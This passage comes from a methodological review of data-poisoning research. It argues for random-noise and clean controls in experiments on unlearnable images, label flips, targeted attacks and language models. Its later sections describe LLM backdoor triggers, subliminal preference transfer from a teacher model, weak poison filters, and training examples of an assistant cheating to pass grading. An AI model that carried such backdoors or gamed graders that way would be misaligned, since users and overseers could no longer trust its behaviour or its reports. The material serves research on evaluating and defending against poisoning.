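Most of the poisons above were designed for models trained from scratch, but many practitioners start from a pretrained one. On CIFAR-10, *When Priors Backfire* found that six earlier poisons left a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with 10.67% to 41.34% accuracy. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the range was 23.17% to 82.72%, and Transferable Unlearnable Examples went from the strongest of the six to the weakest.

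To test whether pretraining was responsible, the researchers gradually replaced the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones. The more layers they replaced, the more effective the poisons became. This supports their explanation that a pretrained network already has useful features and so has less need for a shortcut.

Their own poison, BAIT, is class-wise. They adjusted the perturbations so that, for example, a pretrained surrogate classifies a picture of a ship as a frog when the frog pattern is added. BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. Because BAIT was made with a pretrained surrogate, the researchers also rebuilt three earlier poisons with one. Accuracy under the robust error-minimising poison fell from 74.46% to 56.08%, while the results for the other two changed by 2 points or less. The surrogate therefore accounted for some of BAIT's lead over one rival,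 but BAIT remained far ahead.

BAIT uses one pattern per class, so ten random patterns would be a natural baseline that takes little compute, but the paper's main comparisons don't include them. The closest entry is the synthetic poison of Yu and colleagues, which, like random patterns, is made without optimisation. It left accuracy at 54.20%.

Multi-task models pose a different problem, because a shortcut to a class label may be useless for other tasks. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* trained a single network to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and segment images from the Taskonomy dataset. Existing poisons had little effect on its performance. The paper attributes this partly to conflicts between tasks, since a perturbation that stops a parameter from learning one task may not stop it from learning another.

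A noise control for a model that performs several tasks needs a separate score for each task. Random noise could affect the tasks differently, because finding keypoints may depend on fine detail that scene classification doesn't need. A small drop in the score on one task could therefore be the effect of corruption, even if the poison has no effect of its own.

### New draws and repeated training

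A noise control's score depends on both the noise draw and the randomness of training, which comes from the starting weights, image order and random shifts. A poison optimised from a random starting point has the same two sources of variation, with the crafting run taking the place of the noise draw. If a researcher makes k draws and trains m models on each, the variance of the average score is

> σ_draw² / k + σ_train² / (k × m)

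Here σ_draw and σ_train are the standard deviations due to the draw and to training. Training more models on the same draw reduces only the second term.

For example, suppose σ_draw is 3 points and σ_train is 1 point. The average over ten models trained on one poison has a true standard error of √(9 + 0.1), or about 3.0. A researcher who looked only at the spread between those ten models would estimate it at about 0.3. Training one model on each of ten poisons takes the same number of training runs and gives a standard error of √(0.9 + 0.1) = 1.0.

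Noise takes almost no time to draw, so every control model should have its own sample. Crafting a poison can take hours, so a researcher might make four poisons and train two models on each, which also gives a rough estimate of how much results vary between poisons and between training runs on the same poison. Someone who plans to release one particular poisoned dataset can reasonably train every model on it, but the result then applies only to that dataset.

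This affects how to interpret the standard errors in the 2021 papers. The June score of 6.25 ± 0.17 comes from one of the better poisoned datasets, so its standard error doesn't show how a newly crafted poison would perform. Variation between crafted poisons could also explain why gradient alignment left 36.83% in one of the March paper's comparisons and 44.82% in another, although both used the same training procedure according to the paper's appendix.

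What matters for the control is the uncertainty of the excess drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five noise models score 90.4, 90.7, 90.5, 90.9 and 90.5, and five poisoned models score 88.1, 90.3, 89.2, 87.0 and 90.4. The averages are 90.6 and 89.0, so the excess drop is 1.6 points. The variances of the scores are 0.04 and 2.125, which gives

> standard error of the difference = √(0.04/5 + 2.125/5) ≈ 0.66

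Five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. Welch's method, which allows for small samples and unequal variances, gives a 95% interval of −0.2 to 3.4 points, so the poison may do no more harm than noise. The usual interval, about two standard errors either way, doesn't allow for so few scores. It would run from 0.3 to 2.9 points and suggest a real effect. If the true difference were 1.6 points, the researcher would need about nine models of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it.

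Training a noise model and a poisoned model with the same starting weights and image order may reduce the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, but only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. The researcher calculates the difference within each pair and then the standard error of those differences.

An average can also hide two very different outcomes, as when class-wise noise ruins some models and leaves others almost unharmed. Publishing every score avoids this and lets readers calculate the interval themselves.

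A claim that a poison is no worse than noise needs a narrow interval around zero for the difference in damage. An interval from −0.5 to +0.5 points would support it. An interval from −8 to +8 also includes zero, but the poison could still do as much as 8 points more damage than noise.

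## Poisoning only part of the training set

In most of the experiments so far, the poisoner altered every training image. A victim who collects images from many sources will usually have clean ones too, and these may be enough to train a good model. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a ResNet-18 trained on only the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.56% accuracy. High accuracy after training on a mixture of clean and poisoned images therefore doesn't mean the poison failed.

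To find out what the poisoned images contributed, a researcher needs two controls, both with the same clean images as the poisoned mixture:

- The clean-only control leaves the poisoned images out.
- The mixed noise control keeps those images but replaces their crafted perturbations with sample-wise noise of the same size.

The second control should usually score higher, because a model can still learn from images with independent noise. The exception is a dataset that is already mostly clean. Yu and colleagues report 93.9% accuracy after training on 80% of CIFAR-10 and 94.69% after training on all of it, so adding the last 20% as clean images would raise accuracy by less than a point, and adding them with noise might not raise it at all.

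### Three outcomes

Let A_part be the accuracy of the clean-only control, and let A_noise and A_poison be the accuracies of the two mixtures. If noisy images are worth having, A_noise is above A_part, and a poison that does more damage than noise can have three outcomes:

| Result | What the poisoned images did |
|---|---|
| A_poison is between A_part and A_noise | Helped the model, but less than noisy images would have |
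| A_poison equals A_part | Added nothing, so they were useless |
| A_poison is below A_part | Made the model worse than leaving them out, so they were harmful |

The share of the images' value that the poison's design removed is

> share removed = (A_noise − A_poison) / (A_noise − A_part)

In an invented example, training on the clean part alone gives 81% accuracy, and adding noisy images raises this to 91%. A poisoned mixture that scores 87% has lost 40% of that 10-point gain, one that scores 81% has lost all of it, and one that scores 76% has lost 150%. When the two controls score almost the same, this ratio is unreliable because a small error in either score changes it greatly.

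A result in *When Priors Backfire* shows why the clean-only control isn't enough. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 67.57% accuracy when trained on only the clean 10% of CIFAR-10, and 82.97% when the other 90%, poisoned with Transferable Unlearnable Examples, was added. Training on the whole clean dataset gave 84.10%. The poisoned images were clearly useful, and random noise might have lowered accuracy by the same 1.13 points relative to the whole clean dataset.

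### A worked example

In their 2022 paper on autoregressive perturbations, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mixed six poisons with different proportions of clean CIFAR-10 images. They trained four ResNet-18 models for each mixture. The table shows the mixtures with the fewest and the most clean images, 2,500 and 20,000.

| Training data | Accuracy with 5% clean (%) | Accuracy with 40% clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
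| Clean part only | 74.97 | 90.84 |
| With error-maximising poison | 76.48 ± 1.72 | 87.83 ± 0.74 |
| With class-wise random noise | 70.69 ± 0.87 | 86.40 ± 1.24 |
| With class-wise noise, four blocks | 70.19 ± 3.16 | 88.94 ± 0.85 |
| With error-minimising poison | 67.82 ± 1.92 | 88.32 ± 1.57 |
| With class-wise noise, 16 blocks | 67.24 ± 1.72 | 88.03 ± 0.57 |
| With autoregressive poison | 62.69 ± 5.58 | 87.63 ± 0.68 |

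(The table in the paper swaps the citations for the two optimised poisons, so it is possible that their scores are swapped too.)

With 5% clean data, adding the autoregressive poison lowered accuracy by 12.28 points, although the paper's text gives the drop as about 9%. The researchers call such data "worse than useless", but accuracy varied a lot across the four models. The 95% interval for the autoregressive score includes the clean-only score of 74.97% if the ± figures are standard errors (about 45% to 80%), but not if they are standard deviations (54% to 72%). The evidence of harm is firmer for class-wise random noise, because its interval excludes the clean-only score either way, even though its average drop was only 4.28 points. The error-maximising poison may have added nothing, since its gain of 1.51 points is within its margin of error. None of these intervals allows for chance variation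 in the clean-only score, which has no ± figure.

With 40% clean data, class-wise random noise had the lowest average, 1.23 points below the autoregressive poison. If the ± figures are standard errors, this gap is less than one standard error of the difference, so the ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

The table has no row for sample-wise noise, which would show how much value there was to remove. When every image has such noise, the score is about 90%. If the missing score is also 90%, the error-maximising poison removed about 90% of the images' value and the autoregressive poison about 180%. A reader who saw only the clean-only control might think that the error-maximising poison had failed, even though it had made 47,500 images nearly worthless.

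With 40% clean data, all six mixtures scored 2 to 4 points below the clean-only control. The missing row for sample-wise noise would help show whether the poisons' patterns caused these losses. If that noise also scored 88%, ordinary corruption would explain most of the losses, whereas a score of 92% would mean the patterns were responsible.

### Getting the clean-only control right

The clean-only model trains on fewer images, so it gets fewer updates in the same number of passes. With a batch size of 128 and 100 passes, it gets about 2,000 updates on 2,500 images, compared with 39,000 on the full dataset. If 2,000 updates are too few, its score will be too low and the poisoned images will seem more helpful than they are. For one of its comparisons, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* resampled the clean images until the clean-only dataset was as large as the mixture. The mixed noise control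 avoids the problem because it has the same number of images as the poisoned mixture.

A poison can seem helpful or harmful depending on the clean-only score it is compared with. With 10% clean data, adding the autoregressive poison gave 76.13% in the 2022 experiment and 79.55% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. The clean-only scores were much further apart, at 81.01% and about 70% respectively. The poison therefore seems harmful in the first paper and helpful in the second, mainly because of the control. Differences in training could explain the gap, and a mixed noise control in each paper would make the results easier to compare.

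Chance also affects the control. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a separate clean-only score for each poison. Five of these scores, all from training on half of CIFAR-10, are 81.87%, 87.69%, 87.99%, 88.12% and 88.59%. The lowest is the control for the robust error-minimising poison, which scored 89.03% when its images were mixed with the clean ones. The poisoned images therefore seem to add 7 points, but the mixture's score is only about 1 point above the average of the other four controls.

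Very small differences need the same caution. *When Priors Backfire* reports that BAIT reduced accuracy below the clean-only level by 0.07, 0.03 and 0.53 points when it covered 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, respectively. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a difference of 0.03 points is three images.

If poisoned images raise accuracy more than the same number of clean ones, the control may be faulty. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports such a result in its tests with a low-pass filter. Increasing the clean data from 80% to 90% of the dataset raised accuracy by 0.13 points, from 85.26% to 85.39%. Adding the last 10% as poisoned images then raised it by 4 to 5 points for each of five earlier poisons. The clean-only models and the mixtures probably differed in some other way, such as how the researchers applied the filter.

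The paper's results without the filter are more plausible. With 90% of the data poisoned, training on the clean part alone gave 82.64% accuracy. Adding the five earlier poisons raised this by 0.5 to 3.1 points, and adding FUSE, the paper's own poison, raised it by 0.3 points. Yu and colleagues found similar gains in 2022, from 82.6% to between 85.2% and 85.7% for three poisons. They interpreted the gap as how much information the model gained from the poisoned images.

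### Useless or harmful

Researchers disagree about what counts as successful poisoning. For fully poisoned data, the two criteria are the lowest possible accuracy and accuracy close to random guessing. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* prefers the second and extends it to partly poisoned data. Under this criterion, if 30% of the data is clean, the model should do as well as one trained on that 30% alone.

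The two criteria rank the poisons in the 5% column of the worked example in opposite orders. The autoregressive poison gives the lowest accuracy, which is also the furthest from the clean-only score. The error-maximising poison is the weakest by the first criterion but the best by the second, because its accuracy is only 1.51 points from the clean-only score.

The choice should depend on what the data owner wants. Someone who only wants their photographs to be useless to a company succeeds if the photographs don't improve the company's model. Someone who wants to discourage scraping may prefer to harm the model, because a scraper loses little by collecting useless images.

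But harm is easier for a victim to notice and avoid. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) tested a victim who trains a separate model on the data from each source. The model trained only on poisoned data did very badly on clean test images, and its low score identified the poisoned source every time. A victim who then discards that source returns to the clean-only score, so the poison has made the images useless but no longer does harm. The method requires extra training and a record of where each image came from.

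### Why poisoned images often add little

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* explains the second outcome with the gradients of the loss. Let g_c and g_u be the average gradients on the clean and poisoned images, α the poisoned share of the data and η the learning rate. A small training step changes the loss on the clean images by approximately

> −η [ (1 − α)‖g_c‖² + α g_c·g_u ]

The first term is the progress from the clean images, and the second is the poisoned images' contribution. The poisoned images also reduce the clean loss if g_c·g_u is positive, and increase it if g_c·g_u is negative. If g_c·g_u is zero, they contribute nothing, and the model learns as if it had only the clean images and a learning rate multiplied by 1 − α.

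The paper assumes that the product is zero throughout training, but its measurements support this only after several passes. The researchers trained networks on eight fully poisoned datasets and compared the gradients of clean images with those of their poisoned versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was above 0.99 for five of the eight poisons after one pass, and it was still 0.97 for the autoregressive poison after four. By the tenth pass, all eight were within 0.1 of zero. A network can therefore learn something from poisoned images early on, which fits the early peaks in accuracy seen in fully poisoned training.

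The measurements don't include random noise. If the similarity stayed high for images with sample-wise noise, this would support the view that the poisons' design makes the gradients perpendicular. The formula describes the loss on clean training images, so it doesn't directly predict test accuracy.

The same paper measures the value of poisoned images by the number of clean images that would have raised accuracy as much. Adding 45,000 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones raised accuracy less than adding another 5,000 clean images would have. As a rough comparison, Fowl and colleagues' network scored 90.52% when trained on 50,000 noisy images, about what Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got from 20,000 clean ones. Most of the lost value therefore seems to come from the design of the poison.

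### Claims of large effects

Two papers from 2025 report poisons that do serious harm even when much of the data is clean. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training images with their own unlearnable examples, using perturbations with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixed set.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All images clean | 95.12 |
| Clean half only | 91.16 |
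| Clean half and an existing poison | 92.51 |
| Clean half and their poison | 69.68 |
| All images with their poison | 28.12 |

The clean-only control is the right comparison for a claim of harm, and accuracy fell 21.48 points below it. The paper calls the clean-only score "over 30% higher", which is the relative difference. Sample-wise noise of this size is very unlikely to cause such a drop, so the missing noise control matters less than whether other researchers can repeat the result. In the 2022 tests by Yu and colleagues, adding the poisoned half of the training set to the clean half changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points.

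The half-and-half mixture also seems unusually favourable. Averaged over all the proportions that Zhang and colleagues tested, their poison lowered accuracy by 8% more than the error-minimising poison, but the gap in their half-and-half example is almost 23 points. Their theory doesn't guarantee such a result. They prove that their method can't reduce the estimated Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve, even when some images stay clean. But the proof applies to the mixed training data, and the victim's model is tested on clean images.

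Yu and Sakuma instead trained a deliberately bad model by giving wrong labels to the images that the poisoner controls. They then adjusted the perturbations on the correctly labelled images so that training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images would bring a network's parameters close to those of the bad model. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the poisoner doesn't know which clean images the victim has.

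| Perturbation size | 20% poisoned (%) | 40% poisoned (%) | 60% poisoned (%) | 80% poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

The attack works well only at 25/255, about three times the usual limit. The paper compares all these scores with a single "clean only" figure of 94.2%, although the clean part shrinks as the poisoned share grows, so the comparison is with ordinary clean training rather than a clean-only control. At 8/255 with 80% poisoned, the poisoned images probably helped. The score was 90.9%, which is 3.3 points below the paper's figure but above the clean-only scores of 84% to 88% that other papers report for a fifth of CIFAR-10.

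With 80% of the images poisoned at 25/255, accuracy was 60.2%, far below any of those clean-only figures, so the poisoned images were almost certainly harmful. Random noise is unlikely to explain this, because the earlier estimates suggest that corner noise of about 26/255 on every image leaves accuracy near 86%. The result with 20% poisoned, a 5.8-point drop in accuracy, is less clear. A mixed noise control at 25/255 would show how much of that drop came from corruption.

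### Poisoning whole classes

Some data owners want to protect all the images of one class or one person. When Yu and colleagues applied their synthetic poison to a single class of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 2.7% on that class and 94.7% on the others. Overall accuracy would still be about 85%, so researchers should report the two scores separately. The clean-only control would have no training images of the protected class and would score about 0% on it. The poisoned model's 2.7% is barely higher, so the poisoned images were almost useless for training.

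The noise control is harder to design when only part of the training set is poisoned. If only the bird images have noise, a network can use the grain to identify birds, even when every image has its own noise pattern. It might learn that an image without grain is not a bird and then misclassify every clean bird in the test set. Random noise could therefore protect a class by itself. Researchers can test this by running one control with noise on the birds alone and another with noise on every image, which removes the link between noise and label.

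The same problem affects tests on faces. Yu and colleagues poisoned the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. The trained network recognised those 50 in 13.6% of their test photographs, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. Sample-wise noise on the same photographs wouldn't reveal which of the 50 a picture showed, but it could teach the network that a clean photograph shows none of them.

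## Random controls for changed labels, chosen targets and language models

Many poisons have no pixel norm to match, so their size is mostly the number of examples they alter. A poisoner can change labels instead of pictures, alter a few pictures so that a model misclassifies one chosen test image, or add documents to a language model's training text. A random control for such a poison alters the same number of examples without the poisoner's design.

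| Poison | Size | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | Number of labels changed | The same number of labels, chosen at random |
| Altered images aimed at one target | Number of images altered, and the pixel limit | Random noise of the same size on the same images |
| Documents for a language model | Number and length of the documents | The same amount of random text |

### Changed labels

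A label flip replaces a training example's label with a wrong one. Much of the early work on label flips used support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that the loss SVMs minimise is not robust to uniform label noise, so random flips alone can make an SVM less accurate.

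For a linear model with squared loss, the effect of random flips is easy to calculate. If the labels are +1 and −1 and each flips with probability p, the average label of an example whose true label is y is

> (1 − p)y + p(−y) = (1 − 2p)y

With plenty of data, every weight shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2p. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the scores fall to 60% of their former values but keep their signs, so the model's classifications don't change. Random flips resemble independent pixel noise, which weakens what a linear model learns but can't reverse it. But real models trained on limited data lose accuracy, partly because they fit some of the wrong labels.

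An attacker can do more damage with the same number of flips by concentrating them. If 200 labels are flipped at random in a dataset of 1,000 images, about a fifth of the labels in any large group of similar images will be wrong. If the attacker instead flips 200 labels within one group of 300 similar images, two-thirds of that group's labels will be wrong, and a model will probably learn the wrong answer for that group.

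*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is an early study of label flipping. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), it tested both random and chosen flips, and the chosen ones could damage even models trained to be robust.

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) compares seven strategies for flipping labels, including random flipping. In one comparison with 20% of the labels flipped, four of the strategies raised the error rate to almost 50%, about what guessing would give with two equally common classes. That was about 20 points higher than with random flips, which hardly reached 30%. The other two strategies, simple rules named "nearest" and "farfirst", did no better than random flips, so they might have looked like effective attacks without the random control.

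In a more recent study, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) tested only random flips. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost with 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels flipped.

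| Model | Loss on MNIST | Loss on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.40, 4.15, 7.05 | 1.90, 3.20, 5.00 |
| Linear SVM | 2.75, 3.55, 4.95 | 5.15, 6.60, 6.00 |
| Random forest | 0.55, 0.35, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 |

Khan and Abusager treat random flipping as an attack, but their scores can also serve as the control for a study of chosen flips. If an attack flipped 20% of the MNIST labels and lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 5 points, it would be weaker than random flipping, but the same drop in a random forest would be good evidence that the choice of labels mattered. The smallest differences in the table could be chance, since the researchers used one random seed and 2,000 test images. With that many images, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

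With more than two classes, the control also has to match the attack's original and new labels. If an attack relabels 100 chosen cats as dogs, the control should relabel 100 randomly chosen cats as dogs. Comparing the two shows whether it mattered which cats the attacker chose. A second control could give the attacker's chosen cats random wrong labels, which would show whether it mattered that the new label was "dog".

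### Chosen targets

A targeted attack succeeds if the trained model gives one particular test image, the target, the wrong class that the attacker wants (the poison class). Models make mistakes without any help from an attacker, so the researcher needs the base rate, which is how often a model trained on clean data gives the target that class. Another set of models, trained with random noise on the images that the attacker would alter, shows whether disturbing those images is enough. The comparison is then

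> excess success = success rate with the poison − success rate with random noise

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how much an attack's success depends on its target. The researchers took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They used gradient matching, which works like gradient alignment but aims at a single test image. Each attack could alter 1% of the training set, or 500 images, and the researchers trained eight models for each of the 900 attacks.

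The average success rate was 78.94%, but most attacks were well above or below it. In 58.67% of them, all eight models gave the wrong answer that the attacker wanted, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. A paper's average over a few dozen random targets could therefore be much higher or lower, depending on which targets were drawn.

To predict which targets are easy, Xu and colleagues trained 100 models on clean data for 40 passes each and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly:

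> EPA = (1 / MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{ fₘ,ₙ(x) = y }

Here fₘ,ₙ is model m after pass n, M is 100, N is 40, and the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the result ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). They then attacked the 50 images in each class with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

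Some of the attacks' success on low-EPA images could come from clean models already predicting the attacker's chosen label. One picture of a car had an EPA of 0.0275, so clean models almost always misclassified it, and attacks on it succeeded 98.61% of the time. If the clean models usually called it a truck, an attack aimed at "truck" would seem to work even if it had no effect.

However, the base rate can't explain most of the result. A model gives each image only one label, so the base rate averaged over all nine wrong classes can be at most one in nine, or 11.1%. Subtracting that from 93.83% leaves at least 82 points for the low-EPA planes, far above the 47.28% for the high-EPA ones. The 11.1% limit applies only to the average, because the base rate for a single class could be close to 100%.

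Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and poison class from their comparison of poison classes because models trained on clean data already assigned the target to the poison class. One clean model could account for at most 1,000 of these pairs, one per target, so the count must include mistakes by more than one clean model.

Another of their experiments almost entirely removes the problem. They attacked models that reuse a frozen, pretrained network, and chose only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, so the measured base rate was zero. The bullseye polytope attack still succeeded on 94.7% of the low-EPA targets and 49.8% of the high-EPA ones. The feature collision attack succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively. Low-EPA targets are evidently easier to poison even when clean models classify them correctly.

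Xu and colleagues didn't test random noise on the altered images. The noise would probably have little effect on a target that 100 clean models classify correctly, since 99% of the training images stay the same. The noise control is more useful for targets near a decision boundary and for attacks that alter a large share of the data.

Using more clean models also makes the estimated base rate more precise. If none of eight clean models gives the poison class, the true base rate could still be as high as 31%. If none of 100 does, the limit is 3%. A researcher who has already trained 100 models to calculate EPA can get the base rate for every target and class by counting those models' final answers, without further training.

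As with pixel perturbations, testing only one attack size can hide differences. When the attacker altered 1% of the training set, attacks on dogs succeeded 96.3% of the time on high-EPA targets and 98.8% on low-EPA ones. When the attacker altered 0.1%, or 50 images, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%.

EPA is better at separating extreme cases than at ranking ordinary ones. Over 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. On Tiny ImageNet, it sometimes ranked targets in the wrong order. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of high-EPA targets, which should have been harder, and 25.0% of low-EPA ones. The researchers attribute this reversal to models that had not learned the dataset well. They recommend reporting success on the hardest targets separately. The control scores should cover the same targets, because a low average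 base rate could hide a few targets that clean models nearly always misclassify.

Backdoor experiments also require a base rate, measured by testing clean models on images with the trigger. Khan and Abusager added a small white square to some training images and relabelled them as class 0. The trained models classified between 96.67% and 100% of test images from other classes as class 0 when the images had the square. Khan and Abusager don't report testing clean models on images with the square, but clean logistic regression misclassified only about 10% of ordinary MNIST images, so its base rate on MNIST was probably low.

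### Clean documents and random text

Researchers usually compare a poisoned language model with one trained on clean text. A good clean control has the same number of documents, of the same length and kind, so that the two models differ only in the poison. A random-text control, the counterpart of the noise control, replaces the poisoned documents with meaningless text of the same length.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a clean control to test a poison with no visible sign of its purpose. They instructed a "teacher" model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They removed answers that seemed to refer to the subject and trained "student" models on the rest. To measure success, they asked each student about 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite country", and counted how often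 it named the subject.

The mean success rate was 0.51 (roughly 816 of 1,600 answers) across 32 training runs, one for each combination of two teachers, four students and four subjects. In 32 matched runs on clean data, it was 0.0025 (roughly four of 1,600).

The clean data came from the same teachers, with the same request for short answers but no instruction to favour anything. The control therefore shows that the students did not already prefer these subjects and did not get the preference from training on short answers or from the teachers' usual style. Both kinds of data also shortened the students' answers by about the same amount. GPT-4.1's average answer fell from 273 characters to 32 after clean training and 33 after poisoned training.

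The clean and poisoned datasets may not match exactly, because Draganov and colleagues describe the filters only for the poisoned data, and filtering changes the number and mix of answers. A stricter control would filter the clean answers in the same way and then cut both datasets to the same length. The poisoned teacher also had an instruction that the clean one lacked. An instruction to favour something unrelated, such as bicycles, would test whether having an extra instruction mattered.

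Only a random-text control could show the effect of training text that is equally abnormal but unrelated to the subject. Such a control is unlikely to change the conclusion here, because the result is too specific for general damage to explain. Random text might make a student's answers erratic, but an erratic student would name many different countries, and rarely the United Kingdom.

The same paper uses a random control to judge defences. Filters that look for poisoned examples also shrink the dataset, so the researchers compared them with random removal of 10% of the examples. The attack's mean success was 0.557 after random removal and 0.477 after filtering by a language model that had a full description of the attack. Each mean comes from 16 runs, and the difference is about one standard error if the runs are independent, so the filter may have done no better than random removal. Having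 another model paraphrase every answer reduced success to 0.359, about three standard errors below random removal, so paraphrasing seems to have weakened the poison, although it didn't stop it.

### When any corruption could cause the effect

Random text matters more when the measured harm is something that any bad data might cause, such as worse prediction of ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of harm. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. Their measure was the relative rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

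> Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C rᵃ

Here r is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Δ corresponds to an image classifier's total drop, and Δ measured with the same share of random text would correspond to the noise drop. The paper's figures describe the poisoning as random, so its curves are closer to a noise control than to a test of a crafted poison.

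Halder and colleagues prove that under smooth conditions the exponent a should generally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the harm to a quarter. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and both C and a changed with model size and training length. A random-text score from a small model is therefore a poor guide to the score of a large model, or even of the same model later in training.

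Random text can also be part of the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which random tokens followed a trigger phrase. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Adding 100 documents was not enough, but the attack worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

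The control was the same model without the trigger in its prompt. This rules out general damage, because a model that the random tokens had made worse overall would write badly with or without the trigger. But all 72 models had poisoned training data, so the main experiment doesn't show how a clean model would respond to the trigger. The models trained with 100 poisoned documents largely fill this gap. They had seen the same trigger, but it didn't reliably make them produce gibberish, so the phrase alone can't have been enough to confuse a model.

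Random text would be a poor control for these documents because much of their content is already random. A better control would put the triggers and the gibberish in separate documents. Like shuffling image perturbations, this would keep both components but remove the link between them.

In later experiments, Souly and colleagues used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Some models reacted to the similar phrases just after poisoning, but further training on clean text mostly removed this reaction. The researchers also compared a poisoned model with its clean original on eight standard tests, and no score differed by more than 1 point.

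The same amount of poison is harder to define for a language model. Souly and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack, in which 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A control should therefore match both the number of altered examples and the size of the whole dataset.

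### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisons that barely worked until they were mixed with clean data, although researchers often assume that a poison is strongest undiluted. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The clean data were similar lists written for other users without that instruction. The table shows how often a student model, Qwen3-8B, later answered Michael in German.

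| Training data | Answers in German (%) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0 |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72.0 |
| 5,000 poisoned lists, with as many training steps as the mixture | 0 |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4.0 |

The third row rules out longer training as the explanation, and the fourth rules out the larger number of lists. In further controls, the German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, and also when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers. The mixture never made the student answer other users in German.

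They also ran a matched control with images. They trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits between 0 and 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The network classified 9.8% of patched test digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits between 0 and 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean digits from the other classes lowered it to 6.2%. The effect therefore depends on which clean images are added, not just how many.

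Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the student can't tell which one goes with German. Clean examples show that the task alone doesn't. In their simplified regression model, the share of the teacher's behaviour that the student shows is

> L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

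n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to linking German with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises L to about 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03. The formula doesn't cover every case, because a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

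For these poisons, a comparison on poisoned data alone could wrongly suggest that the poison has no more effect than random text. Researchers therefore need a mixed control that includes the clean data a victim would use.

A suitable random control for the German answers would give Michael lists from a random number generator. Clarke and colleagues don't include this among their main controls, but random numbers are very unlikely to teach a model to speak German to one user.

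Their experiment on misaligned answers is less conclusive. The poisoned examples showed the assistant cheating on tasks under a special prompt that asked it only to pass the grading. A language model judged 6.7% of the student's later answers under that prompt to be misaligned after training on the poison alone, and 15.7% after training on a mixture that was 20% poisoned. After training on the mixture, the figure under an ordinary prompt was 4.5%, so the student had not become worse in general. But unusual training under the special prompt might make answers under it worse even without any cheating in the examples. One could test this by replacing the cheating answers with irrelevant text of the same length, while keeping the prompt and the clean examples the same.
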